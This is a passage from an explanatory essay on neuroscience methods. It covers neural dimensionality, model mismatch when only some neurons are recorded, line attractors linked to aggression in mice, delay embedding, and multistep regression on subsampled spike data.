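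This goes a long way towards explaining an apparent dispute. Wang, Mai and colleagues, in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, imaged the whole brains of larval zebrafish and found that the participation ratio levels off as the sample grows. They recorded about 2,000 spots per fish, each probably containing several neurons, and saw the same pattern in mouse data from other laboratories. The reason is visible if all $N$ neurons vary equally and the mean squared correlation between pairs is $r^2$:

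$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r^2}.$$

With $r^2 = 0.01$, a hundred neurons give a participation ratio of 50, and the ratio never exceeds 100 however many neurons are included. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Manley and colleagues used SVCA and had noted that PCA-based estimates often level off. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* also finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but cautions that this may not hold for every measure.

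Wang and colleagues show that the choice of neurons also matters. If a microscope's window covers neurons with similar roles, widening it keeps adding dimensions, and the growth can look unbounded. A conference abstract on the neuroscience site World Wide gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It reports that correlations between neurons faded over about a millimetre in recordings of more than 30,000 cells in awake mice, made with a modified light beads microscope. None of these studies repeats the million-neuron recording, so the finding still needs an independent check at full scale.

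A hundred neurons can thus be enough to recover the strongest patterns in a simple task. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* supports this for monkey visual cortex, where tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant shared patterns. Samples this small provide very little information about weak patterns.

### What the small dimensions might be

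Alipasha Vaziri, who leads the laboratory that made the recording, suggests in Rockefeller University's account that the small dimensions could reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, though he says nobody knows yet. The evidence for this is mostly that the signals are reliable and that the movements and stimuli the team measured don't account for them, which doesn't single out hunger.

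The unexplained half may also reflect behaviour that wasn't measured. Cameras can miss a tensed muscle or a change in heart rate, so the share of activity that appears related to behaviour depends on how closely researchers monitor the animal. In an earlier recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, detailed video of the face predicted roughly twice as much of the activity as running speed, whisking and pupil size did. Better measurements might shrink the unexplained half further, but they would have to account for thousands of dimensions.

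SVCA makes it unlikely that private noise accounts for the small dimensions, but it can't rule out a disturbance that reaches both groups of neurons, such as a slight movement of the brain under the microscope. A few such disturbances could easily add a few dimensions, but thousands of dimensions seem much harder to produce this way unless each disturbance affects different neurons in different ways.

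The small dimensions may also not correspond to separate variables at all.

### How a few variables can fill many dimensions

In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) distinguishes two beliefs that researchers often confuse. The weak principle is that reducing thousands of neurons to a few dimensions is a convenient way to summarise data. The strong principle is that the brain actually computes with a few variables, which the neurons implement noisily and redundantly.

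Counting dimensions is not an easy way to decide between the two. In the earlier recording of 10,000 neurons, 128 shared components accounted for about 86% of the reliable variance. The team that made the recording called this high-dimensional, but Humphries replies that 128 is only about 1% of the possible number. The count also depends on the time step. In a sea slug's motor system, he found that dimensionality fell as he lengthened the step. More importantly, PCA and SVCA measure embedding dimensionality, which is only an upper limit on the number of variables.

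That limit can be very loose. Suppose a single variable $\kappa$ moves round a circle, and the neurons respond as $\sin\kappa$, $\sin 2\kappa$, $\sin 3\kappa$ and so on. Over a full circle, no two of these responses are correlated, so PCA finds a new dimension for every neuron. A linear regression of the later neurons on the first would show no relationship, although $\kappa$ determines them all.

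Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, build a theory of the brain around this idea. In the simplest version, a network of $N$ neurons computes with one variable:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i r_i, \qquad \tau\,\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \tanh(m_i \kappa).$$

Here $r_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $\tau$ sets how quickly a neuron responds. The encoding weight $n_i$ sets how much the neuron contributes to $\kappa$, and the embedding weight $m_i$ sets how strongly $\kappa$ drives the neuron. Because $\tanh$ flattens at both ends, the responses of neurons with different $m_i$ bend at different values of $\kappa$, which adds dimensions to the activity.

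In one simulation, Dinc and colleagues generated noiseless activity from ten variables. About half the variance fell outside the first ten principal components, in dimensions with little or no correlation to those variables. This closely resembles the mouse result, but it doesn't show that the mouse brain works this way, since the researchers set the strength of the curvature themselves. They also accept that the brain's code may simply be high-dimensional.

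Neural activity does curve in this way in at least some parts of the brain. In *Dimensionality*, Perich (2026) describes recordings of more than a hundred grid cells, which track a rat's position. PCA needed about six dimensions to capture their activity, but the activity lay on the surface of a doughnut, where two numbers locate any point. Perich thinks the claims of high and low dimensionality are probably compatible, and takes no position on which brain regions are intrinsically simple.

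An intervention could help decide whether the small dimensions come mostly from curvature. If they do, Dinc and colleagues predict that pushing activity along most of them will have no lasting effect, and that only pushes in a few directions will change behaviour. Testing this properly requires controlling thousands of individual cells, which they expect to be possible only with a new generation of tools.

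### Variance and importance

A neuron can follow a variable closely without helping to compute it. In the equations above, this happens if $m_i$ is large and $n_i$ is zero. Dinc and colleagues took a network of 100 artificial neurons that stored two bits of information and added 100 such redundant neurons. They also added strong random connections throughout, so that the wiring didn't reveal which neurons were redundant.

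Pushing on the original neurons changed the network's memory, but pushing on the redundant ones only made a readout from them wrongly indicate a change. When the push ended, the redundant neurons' activity matched the real memory again.

Conversely, a small signal may be important. Humphries points to "soloist" neurons, whose activity is largely independent of the rest of the population. A modelling study he discusses suggests that in visual cortex, these neurons respond most consistently to a given stimulus. Dimension reduction tends to discard their activity because it extracts activity that neurons share. SVCA also treats a signal carried by a single neuron as noise, because the signal can't appear in both groups of neurons.

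### Rebuilding a circuit from a sparse sample

Reading a variable at one moment takes far fewer neurons than working out how it will change. Dinc and colleagues reanalysed recordings of mice that had to lick a spout after one image and refrain after another. The recordings averaged about 3,600 neurons per session, across up to eight regions. Decoders needed at most ten dimensions to reach their best accuracy in telling the two kinds of trial apart.

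To see why dynamics are harder, consider a circuit that makes a choice by drifting slowly from an undecided state, $\kappa = 0$, towards one of two stable states. Near zero, the drift depends on $C$, the average of $n_i m_i$ over all the neurons, and its timescale is

$$\tau_{\text{latent}} = \frac{\tau}{C - 1}.$$

The circuit makes a choice only if $C$ is above 1, where small deviations grow instead of dying away as they do below 1. If its neurons respond in 1 millisecond, $C$ must be 1.01 to support a drift of 100 milliseconds. An observer therefore has to distinguish 1.01 from 1 to identify the kind of circuit.

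Suppose the circuit has a million neurons and the two weights have a correlation of 0.9 across neurons. An estimate of $C$ from 1,000 randomly chosen neurons has a typical error of about 0.05, five times the amount by which $C$ exceeds 1. Roughly two samples in five would give a value below 1, leading the observer to conclude wrongly that the circuit can't make a choice. With 100,000 neurons, the error falls to about 0.005 and this mistake becomes rare. Doubling the timescale of the drift takes about four times as many neurons for the same relative accuracy.

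Simulations by Dinc and colleagues are consistent with this. They built a million-neuron circuit and reconstructed it from many random samples of its neurons. The reconstructions reliably kept the two stable states only when the sample contained at least about 10% of the neurons, and smaller samples could lose them. This test was easier than a real experiment because the observer knew the true weights of every recorded neuron, which an experimenter would have to estimate from activity.

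### Looking for a motive

A small sample mostly picks up signals with high variance. In these mice, many of the largest signals reflected what the animal was doing at the time, such as running or grooming. These signals help infer its current state, and they may be indirect evidence about a motive, because a hungry mouse may move more. But the motive may not have its own dimension among the large ones, and it may not vary enough during the recording to be detectable in any dimension.

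Recording a million neurons helps with weak signals, but the recording alone can't identify which of the thousands of small dimensions, if any, represents hunger. An experimenter could feed the mouse halfway through and look for a dimension that changes. A well-fed mouse may also run less, so she would have to compare moments when it was moving similarly before and after the meal. Even then, the dimension might track a full stomach rather than anything the mouse is trying to achieve. To find out, she would have to change the activity along that dimension and see whether the mouse looked for food.

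## Two circuits with similar trajectories and different mechanisms

After obtaining an accurate trajectory from a sample of neurons, researchers often fit a model network to it and study the model in place of the circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested whether this recovers the circuit's mechanism. They simulated two circuits that work in different ways and recorded 5% of the neurons in each. The fitted models reproduced both recordings very well, but both had the same mechanism.

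### Two ways to keep a running total

Both circuits are integrators, which add up an input over time. The system that controls eye position is a standard example. The difficulty is that a single neuron forgets quickly. Without input, its activity falls to about 37% of its starting value within a time constant $\tau$, and the network has to hold a total for much longer than that. Both circuits obey

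$$\tau\,\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + b\,u(t),$$

where $z$ lists the activity of the $D$ neurons, $J$ holds the weights of the connections between them, $u$ is the input, and $b$ sets how strongly the input drives each neuron.

The line attractor relies on feedback. One pattern of activity excites itself, returning through the connections multiplied by $\lambda$, an eigenvalue of $J$. This feedback partly replaces the activity that leaks away, so the pattern fades with a time constant of $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the pattern never fades, and each input moves the state along a line, where it stays. In the simulated network, $\lambda$ was 0.999 for one pattern and 0.2 for the others, which gives time constants of $1{,}000\tau$ and $1.25\tau$. The weights have to be very precise, because lowering $\lambda$ from 0.999 to 0.99 makes the memory ten times shorter.

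In the feedforward chain, each stage excites the next, with no feedback. Activity in each stage decays quickly but is passed on first, so a chain of $D$ stages can hold a memory for a time roughly proportional to $\tau D$. No pattern excites itself, and every eigenvalue is zero. A stage can be a pattern spread over the whole network rather than a single neuron, in which case the sequence isn't obvious in a recording. Qian and colleagues built a chain of this kind into a network of 500 neurons. They also connected every stage directly to the last one, which kept the activity approximately low-dimensional, as it was in the line attractor.

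### The same diagnosis for both

They recorded 25 of the 500 neurons in each network while it added up an input. They then fitted a latent linear dynamical system to each recording. This model treats the recorded activity as weighted sums of a few hidden variables, in this case five, that obey a linear equation. They also gave the fitting procedure the true input, which an experimenter often doesn't know.

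To classify the results, they used a score from an earlier study of aggression in mice. If $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants in the fitted model,

$$\text{line attractor score} = \log_2\frac{\hat\tau_1}{\hat\tau_2}.$$

A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next slowest, and researchers usually take anything higher as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means their slowest pattern lasts more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. That diagnosis is right for the line attractor, although the model underestimated its longest time constant. It is wrong for the chain, because no pattern in the real circuit has a time constant longer than $\tau$.

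Qian and colleagues explain that five variables that each retain an input for at most $\tau$ can form a chain of only five stages. Such a model can therefore reproduce a much longer memory only if one of the variables strongly excites itself.

So recording more neurons may not help if the observer still fits a small model. Observers typically choose the fewest hidden variables that explain a set share of the variance. For these two integrators, they would choose at most two, even with all 500 neurons recorded, and a two-variable model can't contain a long chain. Choosing the simplest model that fits is normally sensible, but here it favours one mechanism over the other.

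### Mistaking an unseen input for feedback

To study the effect of missing neurons exactly, Qian and colleagues used random noise as the input. A "teacher" network has $D$ neurons and weights $B$. A "student" network has only $d$ neurons, one for each recorded neuron, and the observer estimates its weights from the recording. With an unlimited recording, the estimate is

$$\hat{A} = P B S P^{\top}\left(P S P^{\top} + \rho I\right)^{-1}.$$

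$S$ is the covariance matrix of the teacher's activity, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. $P$ selects the recorded neurons, so $PSP^{\top}$ is their covariance matrix. $PBSP^{\top}$ is the covariance between the input those neurons receive from the whole network and their own activity. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\rho$ sets the size of a penalty on large weights.

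When $\rho$ is close to zero, this is an ordinary regression of each neuron's input on the recorded activity. If the observer records every neuron, $S$ cancels and $\hat{A} = B$, which is correct. If some neurons are not recorded, the regression assigns their influence to the recorded neurons that vary with them.

Two neurons are enough to show the error. (This example applies the formula but does not come from Qian and colleagues, and neither does its arithmetic.) Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight $w$, neuron 2 sends nothing back, and the observer records only neuron 2. With the noise scaled so that neuron 1 has a variance of 1,

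$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & w/2 \\ w/2 & 1 + w^2/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neuron 2 receives $w$ times the activity of neuron 1, and the covariance of that input with neuron 2's own activity is $w \times w/2$. Dividing by neuron 2's variance gives, as $\rho$ goes to zero,

$$\hat{A} = \frac{w^2/2}{1 + w^2/2} = \frac{w^2}{2 + w^2}, \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{\tau}{1 - \hat{A}} = \left(1 + \frac{w^2}{2}\right)\tau.$$

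Both true eigenvalues are 0, so the true time constant is $\tau$. With $w = 4$, the estimate is $16/18$, or about 0.89, and the apparent time constant is $9\tau$. Neuron 2 tends to stay active because neuron 1 is still driving it, but the observer can't see neuron 1 and concludes that neuron 2 is exciting itself. In their conference slides, Qian and colleagues call this a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a connection from a neuron to itself). A longer recording won't remove it, because the formula already assumes an unlimited one.

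A careful observer could catch the mistake in this small circuit by checking the model's predictions further ahead, since the estimate depends only on how activity changes from one instant to the next. A neuron with a time constant of $9\tau$ should have a correlation of 0.72 with its own activity $3\tau$ later, but the real correlation is 0.18.

The check is much less useful for a long chain. If 500 neurons are connected in a row, each exciting the next with weight 1, and only the last is recorded, the same formula gives an apparent time constant of about $25\tau$. The predicted correlation after $25\tau$ is 0.37 and the real one is about 0.30, a difference that would be easy to miss in a short or noisy recording.

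Qian and colleagues prove a more general version. If the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain gets longer, the student approaches a short chain whose first neuron retains its activity without decay. One eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as in a line attractor. In their simulations with 25 recorded neurons, the gap between the two longest time constants grew rapidly once the chain passed a certain length.

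### Which circuits cause the error

The error does not arise if the teacher's connections are symmetric, meaning that any two neurons influence each other equally strongly. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 excite each other with weight 0.9 and the observer again records only neuron 2. The slowest pattern in the circuit has a time constant of $10\tau$. The observer estimates the feedback as $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which gives a time constant of $5.3\tau$, and so this time underestimates the memory.

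Qian and colleagues prove that when the penalty $\rho$ is small enough, a student fitted to a symmetric teacher never has a time constant longer than the teacher's longest. If the teacher is a symmetric line attractor with nearly perfect feedback, the student will be one too, even when the observer records few of the teacher's neurons. The limit on time constants also holds for a wider class of networks (those with "normal" weight matrices), in which no pattern excites a different one, but for these networks the proof does not rule out a false gap between the two longest time constants.

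An observer with only a recording can't rely on this result, because whether the connections are symmetric is part of the mechanism she is trying to infer.

Low-rank networks can also mislead. Their connections read a few patterns from the activity and write a few patterns back. Neuroscientists often use them as models of the cortex because their activity is low-dimensional. If the patterns written back don't overlap with the patterns read, no pattern excites itself and all the eigenvalues are zero. The two-neuron circuit, which reads neuron 1 and writes to neuron 2, is the smallest example. When the connections are strong, a student fitted to a network with $r$ such patterns has $r$ eigenvalues near 1. In simulated recordings of limited length, the number was $r - 1$. Students fitted to 5% of the neurons reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly, but had a false line attractor when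 the network had two patterns and a false plane of stable states when it had three.

In a linear network, an eigenvalue above 1 would make activity grow without limit, so fitting never produces one. Real neurons can't fire arbitrarily fast, and in a nonlinear model that includes this limit, the student can have eigenvalues above 1. Qian and colleagues found students that oscillated forever or settled into stable states that the teacher didn't have, and some that missed stable states the teacher had. They tried four fitting methods, including backpropagation through time, the usual way to train a recurrent network. All four gave the wrong attractors. Adding 200 hidden units to the student to represent the missing neurons did not solve the problem.

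The simulations are proofs of concept, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, and can't show how often real recordings mislead in this way. Related errors occur in simulations that resemble biology more closely. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. The unconstrained model largely missed that input and replaced it with false feedback within the receiving population. A model given the possible connections, but not their strengths, recovered the input correctly.

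### A persisting drive to attack

Researchers have used fitted line attractors as evidence about motives. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small region deep in the mouse brain. Stimulating one type of neuron there makes a male mouse attack, and silencing those neurons stops natural attacks. Yet few of them are active specifically during attacks.

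The main analysis used recordings from roughly 130 neurons in each of six mice. Nair and colleagues fitted a model that switches between several linear systems, each with seven or eight hidden variables. In the system most associated with attacks, one variable had a time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average level was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. Individual attacks lasted about five seconds, but the variable stayed high between them. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking ($r^2 = 0.77$).

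From this, Nair and colleagues suggest that position along the line attractor may encode the intensity of an aggressive motive. Among the terms used for objectives, this is closest to a represented target, because it is an internal state that helps to select actions. They also offer a second, compatible reading, in which the variable accumulates evidence and triggers a new behaviour at each threshold.

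Every mouse had a line attractor score above zero, which Nair and colleagues count as a sign of a line attractor. That criterion is far too weak, because the score is above zero whenever the two longest time constants differ. Their methods section gives a more sensible threshold of 1. For comparison, they analysed the medial preoptic area, a nearby region involved in mating, and found scores close to zero, so the method doesn't find line attractors everywhere. But this comparison doesn't address the objection from Qian and colleagues, which concerns circuits with slow activity, because activity in the medial preoptic area was fast.

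The objection applies to some of these claims more than others. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes electrode recordings showing that activity in this region can stay high for minutes after an intruder leaves. Animals are also quicker to attack a second intruder that arrives soon after the first. Both findings are good evidence of a persisting aggressive state, and neither depends on a fitted model. A chain could hold that state as well as a line attractor could.

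The link between time constants and aggressiveness is less secure. In the two-neuron example, increasing $w$ lengthens the apparent time constant even though neither neuron becomes slower. A more aggressive mouse could just have stronger input from unrecorded neurons. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive test requires an intervention.

### Pushing on the attractor

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out such an intervention in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Controlling chosen neurons with a laser requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting, so they recorded from mice that watched other mice fight. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow variable during fighting also did so during watching.

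They fitted a model with one slow and one fast variable and identified the neurons that contributed most to each. Then they removed the other mice and used the laser to activate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

Stimulating neurons of the slow variable raised activity with each pulse. The activity only partly decayed before the next pulse, and it levelled off after the third. Stimulating neurons of the fast variable pushed the state away from the line, and it returned within the interval. If the state had already been moved along the line, it returned to the new position, not the original one. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither variable did not move the state in either direction.

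These results rule out the simplest version of the error, in which the recorded neurons just follow a slow input that the stimulation can't affect. In the two-neuron circuit, the fitted model predicts that a push on neuron 2 will last for $9\tau$, but a real push fades within $\tau$. In the mice, the pushes lasted, and the fitted model accounted for about 85% of the variance in the responses. The results don't rule out a loop that runs through another brain region and back.

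They are much weaker evidence against a chain that includes the recorded neurons. A chain is also an integrator, so it would add up the pulses. The effect of a push on its early stages would last a long time and the effect of a push on its late stages would fade quickly, which could look like a slow variable and a fast one. The return to the new position doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms either. In a linear chain, the effects of two pushes add, so the first effect is still there when the second fades.

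Vinograd and colleagues also activated single neurons and measured the response of others. In about 36% of the tested pairs of slow-variable neurons, one neuron influenced the other more strongly than any slow-variable neuron was found to influence a fast-variable one. They interpret this as a densely interconnected group that sustains its own activity. That may well be right, but 36% is also possible without feedback. In a chain where each neuron can influence only those after it, up to half of all ordered pairs can have an influence. Stimulating both members of each pair in turn would help show whether influence is mutual, which is evidence of feedback, or consistently one-way, which is evidence of a chain.

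The timescale is a better reason to doubt a chain of fast neurons. If activity in each stage decays in 20 milliseconds, the chain would need about 5,000 stages to hold a memory for 100 seconds. Vinograd and colleagues found that their simulated networks matched the data only if signals between neurons lasted about 20 seconds, which suggests slow chemical messengers such as neuropeptides. With signals that slow, a chain of about five stages would be enough.

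Slow signals also reduce how much feedback a line attractor would need. The measured time constants were about 50 to 200 seconds. In the equation that Vinograd and colleagues use for the network, slow signals require an eigenvalue of only 0.6 to 0.9 to produce these time constants, whereas signals lasting 0.1 seconds would require at least 0.998. Most of the persistence could then come from the chemistry of the connections, with feedback lengthening it by a factor of 2.5 to 10. The team later reported that both the slow activity and aggression depend on receptors for oxytocin, vasopressin or both, which fits this account.

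Qian and colleagues mention the experiments but leave open how precisely an experimenter must target a stimulus to tell the two mechanisms apart. One useful test would be to follow the whole pattern of activity after a pulse. In a line attractor, the same neurons should stay active and fade together, whereas in a chain, activity should move from one set of neurons to another. Projecting the activity onto a single slow variable can hide this difference.

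The evidence that the slow variable is a motive is mostly separate from this dispute, but it is incomplete. Stimulating the neurons caused no obvious change in behaviour, but the mice were held by the head with no opponent present. A more direct test would raise the slow variable in a freely moving mouse, without activating the rest of the region, and measure how soon the mouse attacks an intruder. If it attacked sooner, that would be strong evidence that the variable controls readiness to attack. The test would not show whether the mouse attacks to defend territory, to keep a rival from a mate or for some other end, since the same readiness could serve any of them.

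## What can make up for unrecorded units

The models that Qian and colleagues fitted had to explain all of a circuit's activity using only the 5% of its neurons that were recorded. An observer who can't record more neurons may still be able to add information from the history of the signals she has, a statistical model of how her sample relates to the whole system, or a map of the connections.

### The past of a single signal

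In the corkscrew example, neurons A and B fire in a steady rhythm, a quarter of a cycle out of step. Suppose that the observer records only A. Its current rate doesn't tell her where the system is in the cycle, because A passes through each rate once on the way up and once on the way down. An earlier reading settles which it is. If $\varphi$ is the position in the cycle, with $A = \cos\varphi$ and $B = \sin\varphi$, a reading of A taken an angle $\delta$ earlier is

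$$A(\varphi - \delta) = \cos\delta\,A(\varphi) + \sin\delta\,B(\varphi),$$

and therefore

$$B(\varphi) = \frac{A(\varphi-\delta) - \cos\delta\,A(\varphi)}{\sin\delta}.$$

Two readings of A give the exact rate of B, which she never recorded. If she plots A against its earlier values, she gets a closed loop, which is a circle when the delay is a quarter of a cycle and an ellipse for most other delays.

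In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that this works far more generally. Suppose that a system follows a deterministic rule and has settled onto an attractor, a set of states to which it returns after a small disturbance. The attractor has dimension $D$. The observer measures one quantity $y$ and lists its present value together with $2D$ earlier ones, spaced $\delta$ apart:

$$Y(t) = \big(y(t),\; y(t-\delta),\; \dots,\; y(t-2D\delta)\big).$$

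For almost any choice of $y$ and $\delta$, every state on the attractor gives a different list, and the correspondence between states and lists is smooth in both directions. The path of $Y$ is then a copy of the attractor, possibly stretched and bent but with no new crossings.

The number $2D+1$ comes from counting equations. Specifying two points on a $D$-dimensional attractor takes $2D$ numbers. For the two points to give the same list, all $2D+1$ entries must match, which is one more equation than there are unknowns, so normally no such pair exists. Fewer entries are sometimes enough. In the loop above, $D = 1$ and two readings are enough, rather than three.

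The copy preserves properties that stretching and bending don't change, such as the number of dimensions and whether the activity repeats. Levina and colleagues add that an observer can estimate, at least approximately, how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. The observer can also forecast the signal by finding past moments with a similar list and looking at what happened next.

### When the past is not enough

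The theorem requires a generic measurement, which rules out some special choices of $y$. For example, neuron C in the corkscrew doesn't influence A, so no history of A, however long, reveals that C is speeding up. Recording a unit that responds to the square of a variable also fails if the system behaves the same way for positive and negative values, because the signal never shows the variable's sign.

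The theorem also assumes measurements without noise. Suppose each reading of A has a typical error of 1% of the rhythm's amplitude. With a delay of a quarter of a cycle, the formula for B gives an error of 1% as well. With a delay of a sixtieth of a cycle, the two readings are nearly equal, and dividing their small difference by a small $\sin\delta$ raises the error to more than 13%. A longer delay helps with a steady rhythm, but in a chaotic system the readings soon lose any usable relation to each other as the delay grows.

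Forecasting from past readings takes less data when the attractor has few dimensions, because the observer must have seen a similar state before. If "similar" means within a tenth of the attractor's width in every direction, a two-dimensional attractor contains about 100 neighbourhoods and a sixteen-dimensional one contains $10^{16}$. At ten readings a second, visiting each of those $10^{16}$ neighbourhoods once would take about 30 million years.

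Determinism is the hardest condition for a brain to meet. Researchers use delayed readings to predict noisy systems, but Levina and colleagues say that reconstructing a whole noisy system takes more information, including how the recorded units vary together and interact. They describe an equation better suited to such systems, in which two extra terms, one for memory and one for noise, represent the unrecorded units.

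A circuit of two neurons shows how those terms arise. Neuron 2 is recorded and neuron 1 is not. Neuron 1 receives input from neuron 2 with weight $a$ as well as random input $\eta$, and it excites neuron 2 with weight $w$. Solving the equation for neuron 1 gives its contribution to neuron 2:

$$w z_1(t) = \frac{w}{\tau}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-(t-s)/\tau}\,\big[a\,z_2(s) + \eta(s)\big]\,ds.$$

The $z_2$ term is memory, because neuron 2's past activity affects it again through neuron 1. The $\eta$ term looks to the observer like slow noise that lasts for about $\tau$. If $a$ is zero, only the slow noise remains, and an observer who assumes that all noise is fast will mistake it for feedback, as happened with the feedforward chain. An observer who allows for both terms can avoid this mistake, but she has to estimate their form from the same limited recording.

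*NIPS* (network inference with partial state measurements) uses delay embedding to infer a network's connections. Earlier algorithms could infer them accurately but needed the full state of every node.

### A shape without labels

Even when delay embedding works perfectly, the axes of the rebuilt space are only readings of one signal at different times. The embedding theorem determines the attractor only up to a smooth change of coordinates, which can alter what each axis represents and how distances are scaled.

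If a thermostat's furnace heats up and cools down in a regular cycle, an observer can reconstruct that cycle as a loop from the history of the furnace's heat output. But the observer can't determine the thermostat's setting from the loop, just as they can't from the voltage on its wire. Raising every temperature by five degrees, indoors and out, is a smooth change of coordinates that leaves the loop unchanged. The observer learns that the cycle repeats and how quickly, but not which temperature each point on the loop corresponds to.

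*Extracting low-dimensional dynamics from multiple large-scale neural population recordings* (Nonnenmacher, Turaga and Macke, 2017) describes a similar freedom in combining partial recordings. Suppose that a microscope records one group of neurons and then moves to another, and that $n$ hidden variables drive both groups. An analyst can recover the hidden variables from each session, but only in coordinates specific to that session. To align the two sessions using only correlations between neurons at the same moment, she needs at least $n$ neurons that were recorded in both. Also using correlations across time can reduce that number. Without noise, a single shared neuron may be enough if its activity over $n$ successive moments reflects all $n$ variables.

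Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested this on a simulated population of 1,000 neurons with ten hidden variables, where half of each neuron's variance was private noise. Their method recovered the shared directions of activity well over a wide range of overlaps. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) extends the idea by combining recordings from different animals to fill in brain areas that an animal's own recording missed. This can work only to the extent that the animals' brains share the same dynamics. Both methods give the analyst a common coordinate system, but she still has to find out what its axes mean by comparing them with something outside the recording.

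### A model of the sample

When a system is too noisy for Takens' theorem, a model of the noise can take its place. In a branching process, each active unit activates $m$ others on average in the next time step. In a brain, the units are neurons and $m$ is the average number of spikes that one spike triggers. If $A_t$ is the number of active units and $h$ is the average input from outside, the expected activity one step later is

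$$\langle A_{t+1} \mid A_t\rangle = m A_t + h.$$

A disturbance dies out if $m$ is below 1 and grows if $m$ is above 1. An observer who records everything can find $m$ by plotting activity at each step against activity at the previous step and measuring the slope.

With a sample, the slope is too shallow. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, work out by how much. Let $a_t$ be the number of active units in the sample and $\alpha$ the observed fraction. The recorded count fluctuates for two reasons. The total changes, and so does the share of active units that happen to be in the sample. Luck in the sample at one moment is assumed to be independent of luck at any other, so it increases the variance of $a_t$ but not its covariance across time. That covariance is

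$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_{t+k}, a_t) = \alpha^2 m^k\,\mathrm{Var}(A_t),$$

and dividing by the variance of the recorded count gives the slope over $k$ steps:

$$r_k = b\,m^k, \qquad b = \alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(a_t)}.$$

The observer doesn't know $b$, but $b$ is the same for every $k$, so she can measure the slope at many values of $k$ and find $m$ from how fast the slope shrinks as $k$ grows. Wilting and Priesemann call this multistep regression.

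If $m = 0.98$ and the numbers of triggered spikes and outside inputs both follow a Poisson distribution, then $b = 0.1$ when the observer records about one neuron in 230.

| Steps ahead, $k$ | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with every unit recorded | 0.980 | 0.817 | 0.364 | 0.133 |
| Slope in the sample | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

The one-step slope gives an estimate of 0.098 for $m$. If that were right, a single spike would lead to a cascade of about 1.1 spikes on average, including itself, whereas the real average is 50. But the ten-step slope in the sample is 0.834 times the one-step slope, and taking the ninth root of 0.834 gives an estimate of 0.98 for $m$.

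A longer recording doesn't remove this error. In a simulated network of 10,000 units with $m = 0.99$, the one-step estimate was 0.37 from a sample of 100 units, 0.1 from ten and 0.02 from one. Multistep regression gave the correct value in every case, even from a single unit. These simulations usually ran for ten million steps. With fewer units, more steps contain no activity, so the estimate is noisier and the observer needs a longer recording.

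Wilting and Priesemann also tested both estimates outside the simulator, on measles cases in Germany. Doctors there report measles under strict rules, so the official counts should be nearly complete. The one-step and multistep estimates agreed on the full counts. When the researchers randomly deleted cases, the one-step estimate fell but the multistep estimate stayed the same.

### Reverberation in the cortex

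Neuroscientists have disagreed about the value of $m$ in the brain. One hypothesis is that neurons fire almost independently, with $m$ near 0. The other is that the cortex operates at the critical point, $m = 1$, where a disturbance can in principle last forever.

Wilting and Priesemann analysed spikes from the hippocampus of foraging rats, the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat and the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. With time steps of 4 milliseconds, $m$ had a median of 0.984 and ranged from 0.963 to 0.998. Activity at those values fades over 100 to 2,000 milliseconds. They call this state reverberating, and it fits neither hypothesis.

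The choice of method changes the conclusion. The one-step estimate of $m$ from 50 neurons in the cat was 0.271, and the multistep estimate was 0.984. For single neurons, the median one-step estimate was 0.057, which would support independent firing, and the median multistep estimate was 0.954. Wilting and Priesemann regard the multistep result as about the same for samples of every size. That is fair on a scale from 0 to 1, but small differences matter when $m$ is close to 1. Activity fades over about 85 milliseconds when $m$ is 0.954 and about 250 milliseconds when it is 0.984. A single neuron was therefore enough to rule out independent firing in the cat, but not to estimate the timescale accurately.

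The slopes can also decay because of an outside input, even if the neurons don't excite each other at all. Suppose each neuron fires at random at a rate set by a shared input whose correlation over time shrinks by a factor of 0.984 per step. The slopes then follow $r_k = b \times 0.984^k$ exactly, even though the true $m$ is zero. Wilting and Priesemann guarded against changing inputs by rejecting recordings with signs of ramps, sudden jumps or responses to a stimulus, but an input that fluctuates steadily in this way would pass all those tests. The decay of the slopes is therefore good evidence of how long activity lasts, but weaker evidence that the recorded circuit sustains it.

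Even so, the timescale can reflect an animal's current state. Levina and colleagues cite experiments in which the timescale of local activity lengthened with attention. After researchers cut off sensory input, $m$ fell and then recovered within a few days.

### Recovering more than one number

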